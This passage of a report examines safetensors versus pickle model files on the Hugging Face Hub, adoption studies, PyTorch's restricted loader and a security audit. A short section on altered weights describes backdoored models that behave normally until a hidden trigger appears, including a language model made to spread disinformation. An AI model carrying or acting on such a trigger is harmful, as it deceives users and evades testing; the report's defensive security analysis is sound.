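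Some attacks rely on the user to start the malicious program. HiddenLayer found one in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, whose scripts installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Pluto reports that the repository reached the top of the Hub's trending list and drew about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. A safe weights format could not have protected anyone who ran those scripts. A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a repository is safe, either. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, warned that organizations that fetch models by name alone could end up with malicious ones.

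### Altered weights

An attacker can also do harm without running code, by changing the weights themselves. HiddenLayer gives the examples of a face recognition model that accepts the wrong person and a language model that produces disinformation. The attacker can train a model to behave normally until a specific trigger appears in its input, which makes the change hard to find by ordinary testing.

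The safetensors reader cannot detect this, because the altered file can have the same header and the same length as the original.

People cannot easily spot the change either, because a weights file contains millions or billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. An owner reviewing a pull request from SFconvertbot could not easily tell whether the new weights matched the old ones. HiddenLayer advised owners to investigate their repositories for tampering. Someone with a trusted copy of the original model can compare every tensor, as the conversion script itself does, but should do so on a computer that has not executed code from the suspect file.

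## How safetensors became the default and how much pickle remains

When EleutherAI and its partners, the audit's sponsors, published it in May 2023, they also announced the next steps for Transformers. Hugging Face would make safetensors a core dependency, so that installing Transformers also installed the safetensors library. It would make safetensors the format in which Transformers saved models "in a few months", once enough people had a version of Transformers that could open the new files. Version 1.0 of the safetensors library was to follow "in the near future".

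### Two promises kept and one outstanding

Safetensors became a core dependency in Transformers 4.30.0, in mid-2023. The release notes, *pypi transformers 4.30.0*, mention that the library "has been audited". Transformers already preferred a safetensors file to a pickle file when a repository held both, but before that release it did so only for users who had installed the safetensors library themselves.

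Transformers began saving PyTorch models as safetensors files by default in version 4.35.0, around November 2023. According to *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, users could opt out by passing `safe_serialization=False` to the standard save command. Hugging Face flagged the change prominently and asked users to report unexpected warnings about missing weights, or wrong or random output from a model they had saved and reloaded.

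Both symptoms can come from tied weights, where a model uses one array in two places. The *Serialization semantics* page of PyTorch's manual explains that PyTorch's own format preserves the link between tensors that share storage. A safetensors file cannot do this because each byte of its data section belongs to only one tensor. The saving program has to write the array once, and the loading program has to use it in both places. A mistake in either program can leave part of the model without its trained weights.

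More than three years after the announcement, Hugging Face has not released version 1.0 of safetensors. The latest finished version is 0.8.0, and a test version of 0.9.0 came out on 24 September 2026. Programmers often take a version number below 1.0 as a warning that the software may change, but it hasn't deterred many people. Hugging Face's Python package has had 1.6 billion downloads, 93 million of them in a recent 30-day period. Those totals include downloads by automated test systems, and every ordinary installation of Transformers adds to them, so they are weak evidence of how many people chose the format.

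### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

Hugging Face gave up formal ownership of safetensors on 8 April 2026, when the project joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The trademark, code repository and governance passed to the Linux Foundation, but Hugging Face's two core maintainers remain on the technical steering committee and still run the project day to day. Five months later the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The purchase is due to be completed in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

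The April announcement also said that Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core" to save models. Transformers users have had a safe default since 2023, but anyone who calls PyTorch's `torch.save` still gets a pickle file. PyTorch's manual for version 2.13, current in August 2026, lists pickle as the default for both saving and loading. The plan could matter more than the change of owner, because a new default in PyTorch would reach developers who never use Hugging Face's libraries.

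The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes Matt White, a foundation executive, calling safetensors "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". Three research groups have measured which formats people use on the Hugging Face Hub, and their results fit his description much better for new models than for old ones.

### Conversions of older models

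Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, looked at models published before safetensors existed. In August 2024 they listed almost a million repositories on the Hub and kept the 1,032 that dated from before September 2022, contained a model file and had last changed in 2024. They then went through the 4,889 commits (recorded changes) that touched model files and identified each file's format from its contents.

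Only 418 of the commits added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those merged a conversion that Hugging Face's bot had offered. Of the repositories that converted, 394 (98.7%) kept the file they had replaced, which implies that about 399 repositories, or 39% of the sample, had converted.

The 39% figure is probably too high for old models in general, because accepting a conversion counts as a change to the repository. A neglected model therefore entered the sample if its owner accepted the bot's offer in 2024, but not if the owner ignored the offer and did nothing else. About a third of the conversions, 131, happened on one day, 27 March 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face had just released a safer conversion tool in response to HiddenLayer's hijack of the service, but they found no direct evidence for this. One person accepting a large batch of requests would produce the same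 spike.

The researchers also collected the bot's 43,596 requests from 35,094 repositories across the site. Owners had merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. Casey and colleagues take this as a sign that developers distrust the tool or don't want it, but neglect seems at least as likely. Many owners had not asked for the request and perhaps no longer looked after the model, and Transformers could use the bot's copy even if they never answered. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. It was 93% for requests made by Hugging Face's own staff.

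Few owners gave reasons. Only 27 requests had two or more comments from people, and the main concern in those discussions was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported files that crashed on loading or models that performed worse. A fault in the conversion is the more likely cause, because safetensors stores the tensors' bytes unchanged, though Casey and colleagues worry that the format may be damaging the weights. In one discussion, Hugging Face's developers cited tied weights as a reason to double-check.

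### Old repositories and new ones

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on ten dates between January 2023 and March 2025, in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. On the last date, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle file. Pickle was the only format available for 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

Repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, counted by repository rather than by file. Of these, 1.7 billion went to repositories that also held safetensors versions. Transformers chooses the safetensors copy when both are available, so many of those users may never have fetched the pickle file. Repositories that offered only pickle had a little over 400 million downloads a month, which is a safer estimate of how many downloads depended on pickle.

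Qin and colleagues looked only at recent models, in 10,023 repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). Their method was also stricter than that of Kellas and colleagues, who went by file extension and counted every `.bin` file as pickle. Qin and colleagues used extensions only to find 10,125 suspect files, then relied on Hugging Face's scan results. For 1,266 files without a valid result, they ran their own checks, such as loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

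| | Casey and colleagues | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 1,032 | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| When created | Before September 2022 | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Other condition | Last changed in 2024 | At least 1,000 monthly downloads | More than 1,000 monthly downloads |
| How they identified pickle | File contents | File extension | Scan results and tests |
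| Result | 98.7% of converting repositories kept the old PyTorch file | 44.9% contained pickle | 9.3% contained pickle |

The 44.9% and 9.3% figures for pickle come from different sets of repositories, so they don't show a fall over one year. The first covers popular repositories of every age, many from the years when pickle was the normal choice, while the second covers only repositories created after the first count. Both could be true at the same time. If the two samples were combined, and none of the older repositories had changed or lost popularity, pickle's share would be about 32%. This is only a rough illustration because the methods differ, but it shows how slowly new models reduce pickle's overall share.

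The other 90.7% of recent repositories don't all use safetensors, since some offer GGUF or another format. Some of the 9.3% may hold a safetensors copy alongside the pickle file. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM all published pickle files that year, and the most popular one had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Still, only a minority of new, widely used models now use pickle. Because owners rarely delete old files, pickle's share of the whole Hub will fall mainly as people move to newer models.

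### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's developers addressed the problem differently, by changing how their software opens pickle files. They made the restricted loader, `weights_only=True`, the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, probably because it was in PyTorch's nightly test builds by then.

Restricted loading doesn't require anyone to convert files, so it can protect people who download from the thousands of repositories whose owners never responded to the conversion bot. Those people need a recent version of PyTorch and must leave restricted loading on.

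To see how often the loader rejects ordinary models, Kellas and colleagues tried to trace the function calls in the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle, and succeeded for 1,426. In 219 of those, or 15.4%, at least one file would fail to load. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the functions the loader forbids came from widely used libraries, including NumPy and Transformers itself.

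A user whose file fails to load can approve the functions it needs or turn the protection off. PyTorch's error message describes both options and warns that turning it off can result in arbitrary code execution. Some library developers have already turned it off for their users. The language-analysis library flair does this so that its models will open, and one of those models has had over a million downloads. Flair's users have to rely on scanners, which raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

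The restricted loader also provides weaker protection than a format that contains no instructions. PyTorch's manual says the loader does not stop a file from crashing or hanging a program, and that memory corruption might still be possible. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 for CVE-2025-32434, the flaw that let attackers bypass the loader before PyTorch 2.6.

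### How much of the adoption the audit caused

The audit mattered to Hugging Face's schedule, and a bad result would at least have delayed both changes of default. In their announcement, the sponsors credit "the validation of the library" for the decision to install safetensors with Transformers, and the release notes for both changes cite the audit.

But Hugging Face was already well into its move to safetensors when the audit began. Transformers release notes, probably from autumn 2022 and copied by the software-security company Safety CLI, describe work on safetensors as a format that avoids pickle. CERN's release history lists 11 finished versions of the library from before the audit. Casey and colleagues found safetensors files on the Hub dating from six days after the first release, in the repositories for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early language model. The person who added them had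 also contributed to the safetensors code. The conversion tool made its first recorded request on 7 November 2022, and a public log that Hugging Face kept until about April 2023 contains 8,333 requests.

Some users chose safetensors for its speed rather than its safety. One developer, answering a question about the point of the format, played down the "precaution" and said that the files loaded much faster. That is a single comment, but it fits with how Hugging Face promoted both the format's loading times and its security.

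Hugging Face's control of the tools probably explains more than either. Its bot made nearly all the conversions in the sample of older models. Most of the commits that added safetensors files without the bot date from after November 2023, about when Transformers began saving in the format by default. Many of the developers who made those commits may have updated a library and saved their models as usual, without having heard of Trail of Bits. Casey and colleagues also sorted 418 online discussions of safetensors into five themes, none of which was the audit.

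Hugging Face had planned to make safetensors the default before it asked for the audit. If the auditors had found something worse, Hugging Face would most likely have fixed it and switched later, just as it fixed the problems they did find. The audit therefore probably had less effect on whether the switch happened than on when it happened and how confident the participating organizations were in it.

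The audit has had a longer effect on the format's reputation. Kellas and colleagues write that safetensors is considered secure "after independent security audits" and cite two sources, the Trail of Bits report and the sponsors' announcement of it. Both describe a single audit, which took two person-weeks in March 2023.
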